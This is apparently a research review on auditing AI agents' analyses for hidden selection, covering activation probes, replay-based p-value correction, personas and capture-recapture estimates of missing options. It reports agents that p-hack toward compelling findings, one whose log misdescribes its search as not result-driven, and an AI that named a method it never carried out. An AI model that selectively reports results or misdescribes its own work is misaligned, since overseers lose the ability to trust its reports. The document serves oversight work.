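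The original description also mentioned "habit", which the model did not write. The model may have considered that word and dropped it, or the word may have been part of the same idea, since it appeared in a suggested ending about the habit of a rabbit. The descriptions sometimes invent details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only the dynasty. A supplier's name in one description would therefore be weak evidence that the model had considered that supplier.

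Evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning for rhymes or answers in 23 open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which activity representing a future word must both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. Qwen3-14B met this standard over short distances. For example, activity representing "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". But even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that the clearest signs of planning depended on a model's size and design.

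These studies mostly concern words that the model went on to write, but an auditor is looking for what it left out. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a route through a network that had two correct routes and one decoy. They measured how much the model's internal activity before the answer revealed about the correct route it did not take. It revealed 7.6 times as much about that route as about the decoy when routes were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were long. The method gives averages over many networks, so it can't show whether a model considered the other route in a particular case.

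Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for the unchosen path in the activations of Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model, as it made single decisions. Each prompt described a small network with two branches, and the model had to choose the one with the better reward. Sion trained a probe, a simple program that reads activations, to identify a particular stop on the rejected branch from six options. The probe succeeded only if it was right on both of two related networks. It did so in 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A program that used only simple features of the prompt and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%.

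The failure doesn't show that the model ignored the other branch, because the probe may have been too weak to detect it. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because the prompt described both branches and a probe could have detected the answer in traces of the prompt. It could also have identified the stop on the chosen branch and found the other by elimination. Sion ruled out elimination in a follow-up that changed the rejected branch but kept the choice and the candidate stops the same. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

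The buyer would face the same difficulty. If the AI read a brochure from the fourth supplier, its activations would probably contain some trace of that supplier whether or not it compared the prices. Strengthening the trace until the supplier appeared on the shortlist wouldn't show that the AI had already considered that supplier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got Opus 4.6 to write "mouse" in a similar way, but the model may not have considered "mouse" before they intervened.

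Another of Anthropic's methods, the Jacobian lens, lists words that a model's current activity makes it more likely to write at some point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives examples in which the list reveals things missing from the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". But Anthropic describes the listed words as things the model could talk about if asked, which is different from options it compared and rejected. The basic version also handles only concepts that fit in a single token, the unit of text a model processes, and many company names take several tokens.

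All these methods require access to the model's activations. A buyer can get this access by running an open-weight model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for some popular ones. With a commercial model, the buyer would usually have to ask the provider to run the test.

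## What can be learned by running the AI again on altered data?

An auditor who can't see a model's activations can still run the model again. Suppose again that the clinic's AI has reported that the reminder app works for patients over 60 with Monday appointments (p = 0.03). The strength of this evidence depends on whether the AI would have reported the same group if the result had been worse. Replay can help answer that. The auditor resets the agent, gives it slightly different appointment records, and sees which group it reports.

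In *Inference after coding agents*, the economists Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich use such replays to correct p-values. Their correction needs only two rates, which the auditor can estimate by counting, whereas the document weighting described earlier needs a recorded probability for every choice an agent makes.

### From replays to a corrected p-value

The agent first analyzes the full data as usual. The auditor keeps its final code and the p-value it reported, here called u, and then takes four steps:

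1. Draw many smaller datasets at random from the original one.
2. Run the agent's original code on each. Datasets with a p-value of u or lower form the favorable group, and the rest form the unfavorable group.
3. Reset the agent, give it the original prompt and one of the small datasets, and let it choose an analysis from scratch. Repeat this in both groups.
4. Count how often the agent picks its original analysis again. Call the share a₁ in the favorable group and a₀ in the unfavorable one.

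The second step takes little time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it, so an auditor can sort thousands of datasets before rerunning the agent once.

Now suppose the app has no effect. If the clinic had fixed the analysis in advance, its p-value would be u or lower with probability u. A share u of all the datasets the clinic might have collected would therefore be favorable, and a share 1 − u would be unfavorable. The agent would report this analysis in a₁ of the favorable ones and a₀ of the others. The corrected p-value is the share of those reports in which the result looks at least as good as the one the agent actually gave:

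corrected p = (u × a₁) ÷ (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

Say the clinic's agent picks the over-60s on Mondays again in 60% of favorable replays and 20% of unfavorable ones. Out of 1,000 datasets with no real effect, 30 would be favorable, and the agent would report this group in 18 of them. It would also report it in 194 of the other 970. So 18 of its 212 reports about this group would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower:

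(0.03 × 0.6) ÷ (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 0.018 ÷ 0.212 ≈ 0.085

The finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

If the agent picked the group equally often in favorable and unfavorable datasets, the formula would return 0.03 unchanged. If it picked the group only in favorable datasets, a₀ would be zero and the corrected value would be 1, since every report about the group would show a result at least this strong. An agent that always reported the smallest of 20 independent p-values would get a corrected value of 0.46, which matches the chance calculated earlier that the lowest of 20 p-values is 0.03 or less.

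Sorting the datasets matters because the app may work. If it does, far more than 3% of the small datasets would be favorable, and a simple count of all the replays would mix the agent's habits with the app's effect. The formula takes only the two rates from the replays, and the 3% is built in.

### Why the small datasets contain no repeated rows

Statisticians often resample data with the bootstrap, which draws as many rows as the original has but can draw the same row more than once. On average, about 37% of the original rows are missing from the result, and others appear two or three times. This isn't a problem when computing an average, but an agent reading the file may notice that one patient has three identical records and spend its time on the duplicates instead of the question.

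A bootstrap sample nearly always contains repeated rows, which fresh data would not. Even with only ten rows, about one sample in 2,800 has no repeats. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore use subsampling, which draws fewer rows and never repeats one. They also had to edit the codebook, the file describing the data, because agents noticed that the sample size it listed didn't match the data and tried to reconcile the two.

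Subsampling has a second advantage. The agent chose its analysis partly because of quirks in the full data, and a small sample carries fewer of those quirks. If each subsample contains a share s of the data, and the agent picks the analysis with overall probability r, the quirks can distort its selection rate by at most:

√(s ÷ 2 × ln(1 ÷ r))

With the clinic's r of 0.212, the bound allows an error of 28 percentage points for subsamples of one tenth of the data and about 3 for subsamples of one thousandth. Real errors are probably much smaller, because the bound covers the worst conceivable agent, but the guarantee is only reassuring for very large datasets.

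The rows also have to be independent of one another, so if patients come from 46 countries, the auditor should draw whole countries with all their patients. The method doesn't cover data in which each observation depends on the previous one, such as daily sales.

### Tests with no real effect

To see how often agents report false findings, the researchers invented a job-support program with 2,000 participants. It had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after six and twelve months. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and allowed it to explore the data.

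The main result had a p-value of 0.05 or lower in 98% of GPT-6-Luna's reports, 88% of GPT-6.1-Sol's, 74% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's. With a test chosen in advance, this would happen 5% of the time when there is no effect. Nearly all of the excess came from the choice of which results to report, because the agents' programs gave false alarms on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets with no effects.

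The correction was simulated only on Luna, with 640 replays for each of 99 datasets. It cut the share of significant results from 98.0% to 5.1%, where a corrected result counts as significant only if the upper end of its 95% margin of error is below 0.05. The 5.1% represents five datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay picked the original analysis, and these were counted as not significant. Leaving them out gives 5 of 80, or 6.3%, which is still compatible with 5%.

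Invented data might be unrealistically tidy, so the researchers also used data from three published studies. They shuffled the treatment labels in two experiments, one on a workplace wellness program and one on financial information for working mothers, and added an imaginary treatment to a consumer survey. Luna found a significant result in 97.1% of 102 datasets, and the correction reduced this to 5.9%.

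It also discards some real findings. The table shows how often each approach detected an effect when the job program really did raise employment:

| Increase in employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's analysis, run on new data | Agent's analysis, after replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

Replay is therefore most useful when the clinic can't simply test the finding on next month's appointments.

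### Minimum wages and immigration

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase and compared the changes in employment. Gunsilius and colleagues gave this famous dataset to several agents and asked each for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. One agent, Luna, reported that the increase added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, not counting managers.

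In the second application, Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a prompt from an imaginary policy group that favored more open immigration. The question was whether immigration erodes public support for the welfare state. Luna reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to want the government to support the unemployed.

| Agent and data | Reported p | Picked again, favorable | Picked again, unfavorable | Corrected p |
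|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, wages | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra, wages | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, wages | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, wages | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 |
| GPT-6-Luna, immigration | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 0.030 |

In the wage data, each of the three GPT agents picked its analysis roughly twice as often when it looked good. Luna's corrected p-value stays below 0.05, but the upper end of its margin of error is 0.052, so the finding is no longer significant under the researchers' rule.

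Much of this selection came from choosing among four ways of counting employees and deciding whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Luna picked each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value, and one of them 12.6 times as often. Yet a reviewing model found no major errors in 98.5% of Luna's replayed analyses.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection. In 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It might have recognized the data, since it named Card and Krueger in 19% of replays, but the two rates were also nearly equal on a disguised version (77.7% and 77.2%). The same model reported false findings on 74% of the simulated datasets, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a model is reliable on others.

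The immigration finding remained significant at the 0.05 level after the correction. Luna's rate in the favorable group was 2.42 times its overall rate, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, with an upper limit still below 0.05. Luna had tried six survey questions and chosen this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate", even though a negative result was what the policy group least wanted. In its log, Luna described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and anyone relying on that description would have concluded that no correction was needed.

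### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Correcting for the number of tests is not enough, although agents often do it without being asked. In the wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and multiplied its p-value by 26, raising it from 0.027 to 0.70.

Correcting for the number of tests is valid only if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and the list includes everything the agent might have reported. Sol counted only the 26 tests it happened to run. On other samples of the same restaurants it counted from 6 to 194, and when the researchers shuffled the state labels it counted up to 1,252. Between 25% and 36% of its replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Sol's list was therefore incomplete, yet correcting for it still made the finding non-significant. Across all the replays Sol chose 129 different analyses, and correcting for just 38 would raise the p-value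 to 1. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

Even a complete list protects a reader only on average, across all the analyses the agent might report. Suppose the clinic's agent mentions the over-60s on Mondays only when their p-value is 0.03 or lower. Every report about that group will then have a p-value that low, whether or not the app works, and multiplying the p-value by the number of groups doesn't change that.

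The agents also handled significant findings inconsistently. On the simulated data with no effects, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three corrected nearly all of theirs. None of the agents returned the corrected number as its main p-value, and the corrected number appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports with significant findings. However, 65% of the openings from Sonnet and 54% of those from Opus, both Claude models, included a warning that the finding fails, for instance because chance could explain it, compared with only 1% of Luna's.

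Inconsistency can also cause real effects to be missed. Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and for none in the other nine. With those corrections, 30 of the 49 findings were significant. The researchers then compared each p-value with those from 51 runs in which Sol reported the same analysis on data with no effect, and 39 findings were significant by that standard.

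### Varying the prompt instead of the data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, changed the prompt and kept the data the same. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief (for example, that immigration weakens support for welfare), and then told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also uses personas, as a controllable substitute for the differences between human analysts.

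The agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration surveys, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposite views. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries, which removed any real connection, a smaller gap remained.

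According to the logs, the gap arose after the first round, in which the two kinds of agent got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged as they explored different measures, and each kind tended to choose a final result closer to its belief than its average late attempt was. Reviewing models passed 86% of the final reports across four research questions, so checking the reports one at a time would not have removed the problem.

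Miao and colleagues propose to judge a result by its place among all the analyses that agents with different personas tried. They call this an m-value:

m = 2 × share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction

For the immigration question, 60 runs costing about $100 in total produced 4,392 analyses that passed review. Human teams had reported results from the same surveys. If those results had been typical of the collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. This suggests that the teams also reported selectively, although people may simply make different choices from agents.

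An m-value measures how unusual a result is, not how often chance would produce it. Like a multiverse analysis, it can't reveal a flaw that most of the analyses share. It also depends on the personas. Adding a few agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make extreme negative results look less unusual, even with the same data.

Luna's immigration finding shows how the two methods can differ. The replays showed that Luna favored the finding when it was significant. But the finding was unremarkable when Gunsilius and colleagues compared it with 811 analyses from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and nonpartisan prompts. About 12% of those analyses were at least as negative, for an m-value of 0.23. The two results are compatible because many other analyses gave a similar answer.

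Personas may also be losing their effect. When the same researchers repeated the experiment on a corrected version of the data, Sonnet 4.6 again reported results that matched its assigned beliefs, but no agent running Sonnet 5.5 or Luna reported a significant result in its persona's direction. Both of those models readily reported false findings when asked for a compelling one, so an auditor who tested them only with personas might have wrongly concluded that they don't select results.

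For the clinic, an m-value would help determine whether another reasonable analyst would have reached a different conclusion. The replay correction is better suited to checking whether this agent chose the Monday group because of its p-value.

### When the correction goes wrong

The correction depends on recognizing when a replay has picked the same analysis. After each run, the agent describes the model it used and the hypothesis it tested, then compares this description with the original. Agents word things differently, so somebody has to judge which differences matter. In the wage study, a second model did this.

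Small errors in judging whether a replay chose the original analysis can greatly change the corrected p-value. In the simulation, Luna picked its original analysis in 10.1% of favorable replays but only 0.31% of unfavorable ones, which corrects a reported p-value of 0.005 to 0.14. If the judge also mistook one in a hundred different analyses for the original, the rates would appear to be 11.0% and 1.3%, and the corrected value would be 0.04, so a result that should fail the test would pass. Missing real matches does less harm if it happens equally often in both groups, because the error then cancels out of the formula.

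The agent must also behave similarly on small and large datasets. Suppose the app works for one other group of patients, and the effect is three standard errors from zero in the full records. In a tenth of the records, it would typically be only about one standard error from zero, and the agent might not notice it. An effect that shaped the original choice would then have little influence on the replays, and running more of them would only measure the wrong rates more precisely. Both applications used much larger subsamples than a tenth: 150 of 410 restaurants and 16 of 46 countries, each more than a third. Larger subsamples resemble the full data more closely but also retain more of its quirks.

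Agents choose some analyses too rarely for replays to check them. If an agent picks its original analysis in 1% of replays, there is about a two-thirds chance that it won't pick it in any of 40 replays. An open-ended prompt like "find me something interesting" makes this worse, and better agents may not solve it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that AI analysts working on the same question did not converge on one best analysis, and that AI peer review didn't eliminate the differences. Where they did converge, they seemed to be copying examples. A narrower prompt would help, but it would take away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

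The person must write the prompt before seeing any results and not change it afterward. If the clinic's manager dislikes the first answer and rewords the request, the manager is selecting too, and rerunning the final prompt doesn't reproduce that selection. Hidden runs cause the same problem, so an auditor still needs a record of every run. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn.

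Replays can also be expensive. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run. At that price, the 640 replays in the simulation would cost about $1,100 for one p-value, and the 3,000 in the wage study about $5,000. Those sums are small for a drug trial but far too much for a clinic's question about Mondays. The researchers reduced the number of replays by a factor of three to five by using a small pilot to decide how to divide them between the two groups.

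### Code and plans without p-values

Most code and plans come without a p-value, so an auditor can't use the formula on them. The formula requires the probability u that a fixed test would look this good if there were no effect, and a choice between two cloud services has no such probability. The auditor can still reset the AI, run it again on altered data and count how often it makes each choice.

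The clinic's plan recommended the app over text messages. An auditor could draw 200 random samples of appointment records, work out whether the app or the messages would have saved more in each, and ask the AI for a new plan each time. If the AI recommended the app in 90% of the samples that favor the app and 88% of those that favor the messages, the nearly equal rates would be a warning that it recommends apps whatever the records show. Similar rates would be good news if the AI were choosing a statistical test, because they would mean that the p-value did not influence the choice.

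If the rates were 90% and 20%, the AI would be responding to the evidence, which is what the clinic wants. The manager should still check how many of the 200 samples favor each option. If 105 favor one and 95 favor the other, the original recommendation may have depended on which patients happened to be in the file.

Reports that compare products or methods fall in between. Miao and colleagues suggest that agents could vary the benchmark, the software or the measure of success, and check whether the published result is typical of the results these alternatives produce. For example, one AI model might beat another on the benchmark used in the report but on few others.

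Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes agents that fix software by making targeted changes and testing them in canary experiments, which release a change to a small share of users first. The statistical tests remain valid even if the agent or a human operator stops the experiment as soon as the evidence is strong enough. These experiments collect new data after the agent has chosen its change, so the choice doesn't distort the result the way it did with the clinic's p-value.

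A canary experiment can show that a change works, but not that the agent passed over a better one. Replay has the same limit, because if the AI never generates phone calls as an option, they will be missing from all 200 of the clinic's plans.

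## How can missing options be estimated when no record of the search exists?

Replay requires an AI the auditor can reset. Often the auditor has only the finished work, such as two shortlists from different systems or a folder of old reports, and no log of the search. Biologists and economists have long worked with similarly incomplete samples. Some of their methods can estimate how many options are missing, and others what the missing results would have shown.

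### Two lists and their overlap

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second batch and see what share of it carries a mark. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works on lists. Suppose the buyer asks two AI systems for suppliers. One names 12 and the other names 10, with 6 on both lists:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

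The second system found 6 of the first system's 12 suppliers, or half. If it also found half of all suppliers, its 10 names imply a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different names, so about four are missing.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. Chapman's formula, a version for small samples, gives (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4, with a margin of error of about six either way. The lists are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about nine missing suppliers.

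The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a supplier on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose the market really has 30 suppliers. Independent lists of 12 and 10 would share about four names. If both systems favor famous firms and their lists share six names, the formula estimates only 20 suppliers, and with eight shared names it estimates 15.

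Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If one list gives a shared supplier under its parent company's name and the auditor doesn't notice, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 24. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again. Suppliers invented by an AI have the same effect, so the auditor should remove them first. The auditor also shouldn't show the first list to the second system and ask for something new, because that would shrink the overlap and make the estimate far too high.

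### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects indicates how many defects nobody found.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using eight versions of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA. The researchers combined the inspectors' results into every possible team of two to six people and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

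The estimates were mostly too low. For teams of two, the model behind the two-list formula had a median error of −45%, so a typical estimate for a document with 20 defects would be 11. Two other models had median errors of −36% and −52%. With three inspectors, the errors of these models shrank to between −28% and −34%. Briand and colleagues concluded that capture-recapture is too inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

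One reason is that some defects are harder to find than others. Most inspectors report the easy ones, which raises the overlap between their reports, and hardly anyone reports the hard ones. With four or more inspectors, the models that allow for differences in difficulty did best.

Briand and colleagues also tested correcting estimates for their usual error, for example by dividing an estimate by 0.55 if estimates tend to be 45% too low. The correction roughly tripled the variance of the two-inspector estimates. On individual documents, it left the worst underestimates too low and turned moderate ones into overestimates.

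They also cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero. This is surprising given the fault-tree experiments, but the inspectors had searched the document themselves, while the students had only looked at someone else's diagram.

### Adding a different kind of list

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from AI agents' logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, once in each run of the main experiment, shut down the software that delivers two of the logs. A third record, which the outage did not affect, showed the final state of the agents' working environment, so it missed any action that a later one had overwritten or undone. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them appeared in none of the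 three records.

With all three records, the 95% margin of error contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two logs, the margin contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. The same outage had hit both logs, so they tended to miss the same actions.

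Two AI systems trained on similar text resemble those two logs. A trade register, or a list that a purchasing manager writes from memory, is more like the third record because its gaps have different causes. The buyer should therefore compare an AI's list with one of these rather than with another AI's list.

Even then, the suppliers that the AI misses must be as likely to appear in the register as the ones it finds. If small firms tend to be missing from both, the estimate will again be too low. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third record couldn't show. The share of margins that contained the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the margins barely widened, so an auditor looking only at the estimate would not have noticed the problem.

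Adding more lists helps only partly. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains that standard models for three or more lists allow some lists to depend on one another. These models still assume that no extra dependence involves all the lists at once.

### Why lists from AI systems overlap too much

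That assumption is doubtful for AI systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents' research may be more correlated than people's because agents share weights, training data and training methods. Ten papers that rest on the same hidden assumption are weaker evidence than ten independent papers. The paper also warns that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Its argument is about research errors, and it does not measure how much lists of options overlap.

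*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. Better models may not reduce this correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

A standard formula shows how little additional answers contribute when they are correlated:

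effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages. Their outputs had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were equivalent to about 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.52) ≈ 1.6 independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between errors from the same model, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent models.

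These are correlations between errors, so the buyer can't use them to correct the estimate of 20 suppliers. Together with the measured similarity of AI systems' ideas, they suggest that the overlap is too large, so the true total is probably higher than 20.

The estimate will also be too low if there are options that none of the generators can produce. Suppose a market has 50 suppliers, but both systems can name only the same 20. Even if their lists were otherwise independent, the formula would give about 20, and longer lists would narrow the margin of error around that number without bringing it closer to 50.

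### Options that appear only once or twice

Repeated runs of a single generator can also indicate how many options are missing. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a bracket design 20 times and gets nine distinct designs. Four appear once, two appear twice and three appear four times each. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate based on the rarest ones:

minimum total = distinct designs + (designs seen once)² ÷ (2 × designs seen twice)

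Here that is 9 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 13, so at least four designs are probably missing.

To see why this works, suppose each rare design appears m times on average in 20 runs. For every design that never appears, about m designs appear once and m²/2 appear twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice cancels m and leaves the number never seen. If some designs are rarer than others, the true number of unseen designs is higher, so the formula gives a minimum.

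A version for small counts gives a lower answer, 9 + (4 × 3) ÷ (2 × 3) = 11. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use this version to estimate how many useful phrases their search for better prompts has not yet found. They note that the estimate covers only what their sampling process could still produce. The engineer can conclude that a few designs are probably missing, but can't tell from 20 runs whether the number is two, four or more.

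The same counts can help the engineer decide when to stop. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the Good-Turing coverage formula to the distinct meanings in a model's answers. For the brackets, the formula gives an estimated chance of 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 80% that the next run will repeat a known design. If each run costs $2, finding the next new design should cost about $10.

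Very rare designs barely affect these counts. Suppose the generator could also produce a hundred other designs, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per run. The chance that none of them appeared in 20 runs would be 82%, and in that case the estimate would still be 13. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) notes that estimators in the Chao family are designed for when all species are equally common, and reports that its own estimators did better in other cases.

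False options can push the estimate up. Snyk (2026), a company that sells code-security tools, had AI models look for security flaws in the same code five times. They reported 161 possible flaws that weren't on Snyk's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five, so at most 59 appeared exactly twice. Chao's formula for five runs then suggests that at least 43 more are missing:

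(4 ÷ 5) × 80² ÷ (2 × 59) ≈ 43

But a flaw reported only once may well be a false alarm. If half of those 80 reports were false and the others were all real, the estimate would fall from 43 to 11. An auditor should check whether the flaws reported only once are real before using the formula.

The formula is also unstable when few items appear exactly twice, because it then divides by a small number. In the NASA inspections, some of Chao's estimators had the smallest median errors but occasionally far overestimated the number of defects. One estimate for a team of three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

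### How many theorems can a model name?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to nine language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked most of the models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used the theorems that appeared only a few times to estimate how many new ones would appear in 100 times as many requests.

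| Model | Distinct theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimated total is higher for GPT-4o because its counts contained relatively more rare theorems.

To test the method, Li and colleagues estimated how many new theorems would appear in data they had held back. The estimates were close even when the held-back part was three times as large as the part they used. But the totals in the table rely on a hundredfold extrapolation, far beyond what the test covered, and some can't be right. The estimated totals for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds, theorems included. Gemini's totals have the same problem, as do Mistral's for diseases.

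The totals also rose when the researchers gave clearer instructions, asked for longer lists or used settings that make the output more random. They are therefore better understood as a property of the model, prompt and settings together than of the model alone, although Li and colleagues call them the model's internal knowledge. An engineer who uses one prompt to request bracket designs can estimate only how many more designs that prompt could produce with the same model and settings.

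A narrow generator can produce a larger share of its estimated options than a broad one, so that share is a poor measure of thoroughness. The researchers asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it might find appealing. The smaller Llama model gave 770 distinct answers out of an estimated 3,386, or 23%. DeepSeek-V3 gave seven out of an estimated ten, or 70%.

An auditor who leaves the estimate to an AI should check that it did the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an AI had to estimate how many unique documents several overlapping sources contained. In one run, the AI named capture-recapture as its method but never carried it out. Instead, it assumed a size for each source, and its total was about a tenth of the true 1,505.

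### Gaps in a collection of reports

A large collection of old reports can reveal missing results. Suppose a group of clinics has 200 AI-written reports on small changes to its services. Each gives an estimated effect and its standard error, but there are no logs. Medical researchers have the same problem with published trials, and they look for gaps in the reported results.

One method is the funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. If every result gets reported, imprecise estimates scatter widely on both sides of the average and precise ones lie close to it, so the points form a funnel. If the AI tends to drop imprecise results that look unfavorable, one corner of the funnel will be nearly empty. A funnel can also be lopsided when no results were dropped. For example, small trials may take place at clinics where staff put more effort into the change,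 so it works better there.

In 2014, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced another method, the p-curve, which uses only p-values below 0.05. If there is no effect and each study ran one planned test, these p-values are spread evenly, so half of them are below 0.025. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 89% would be below 0.025. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests someone kept adjusting the analysis until the result became significant.

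The p-curve can fail badly with an AI that runs many tests and reports the smallest p-value:

| Source of the significant p-values | Share below 0.025 |
|---|---|
| One planned test, no effect | 50% |
| Smallest of 20 independent tests, no effect | 62% |
| Smallest of 100 independent tests, no effect | 93% |
| One planned test, 80% chance of detecting a real effect | 89% |

The best of 100 tests on pure noise would therefore look like strong evidence of a real effect. If the AI instead stopped at its first significant result, its p-values would be spread evenly and the method would correctly suggest no effect.

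In 2019 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy proposed a model of the reporting itself. It uses the z-score, which is the effect divided by its standard error and is significant at the 5% level beyond about 1.96:

results reported at a given z-score = results obtained at that z-score × chance of reporting them

Suppose 30 of the 200 reports have a z-score between 1.96 and 2.16, and six have one between 1.76 and 1.96. Without selection, two narrow, adjacent ranges should contain similar numbers of reports. Results just below the significance threshold therefore seem to be reported only a fifth as often as those just above it. If the same is true of all nonsignificant results, the auditor can count each reported one five times. This is like weighting documents by their chance of being read, except that the auditor estimates the chance of selection from the reports themselves.

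The correction fails if the AI never reports a nonsignificant result, because there are then no such results to give more weight to. It also assumes that the AI drops results rather than changing them. Suppose each range originally contained 18 results, and the AI adjusted 12 of the nonsignificant ones until they became significant. The counts would again be 30 and six, although no result is missing.

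Andrews and Kasy's full method also needs either repeats of the original studies or the assumption that precise and imprecise studies investigate effects of similar size. Two hundred reports by one model on the same patient records would be a poor substitute for 200 independent studies.

None of these methods can detect selection from a single report, such as the clinic's finding about Mondays, because a plot with only one point can't show a gap.

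### Results known only for the selected options

Sometimes the auditor has a full list of options but knows the results only for those the AI selected. A company might learn how reliable its approved suppliers are but never try the rejected ones. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for this kind of problem. It uses two equations:

selection: the AI approves a supplier if a × z + v is above zero

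outcome: reliability = b × x + u, known only for approved suppliers

Here z and x are features that the auditor can see, a and b measure how much those features matter, and v and u stand for everything else. If the AI notices signs of quality that the auditor can't see, v and u will be correlated, and approved suppliers will be better than x alone predicts. If all these other influences follow bell curves, the average difference is:

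difference = c × λ

c measures how closely v and u are related. λ is higher when the chance of approval is lower, because a supplier that gets through a stricter selection tends to have more in its favor. It is about 0.50 when the AI approves 70% of suppliers and about 1.16 when it approves 30%.

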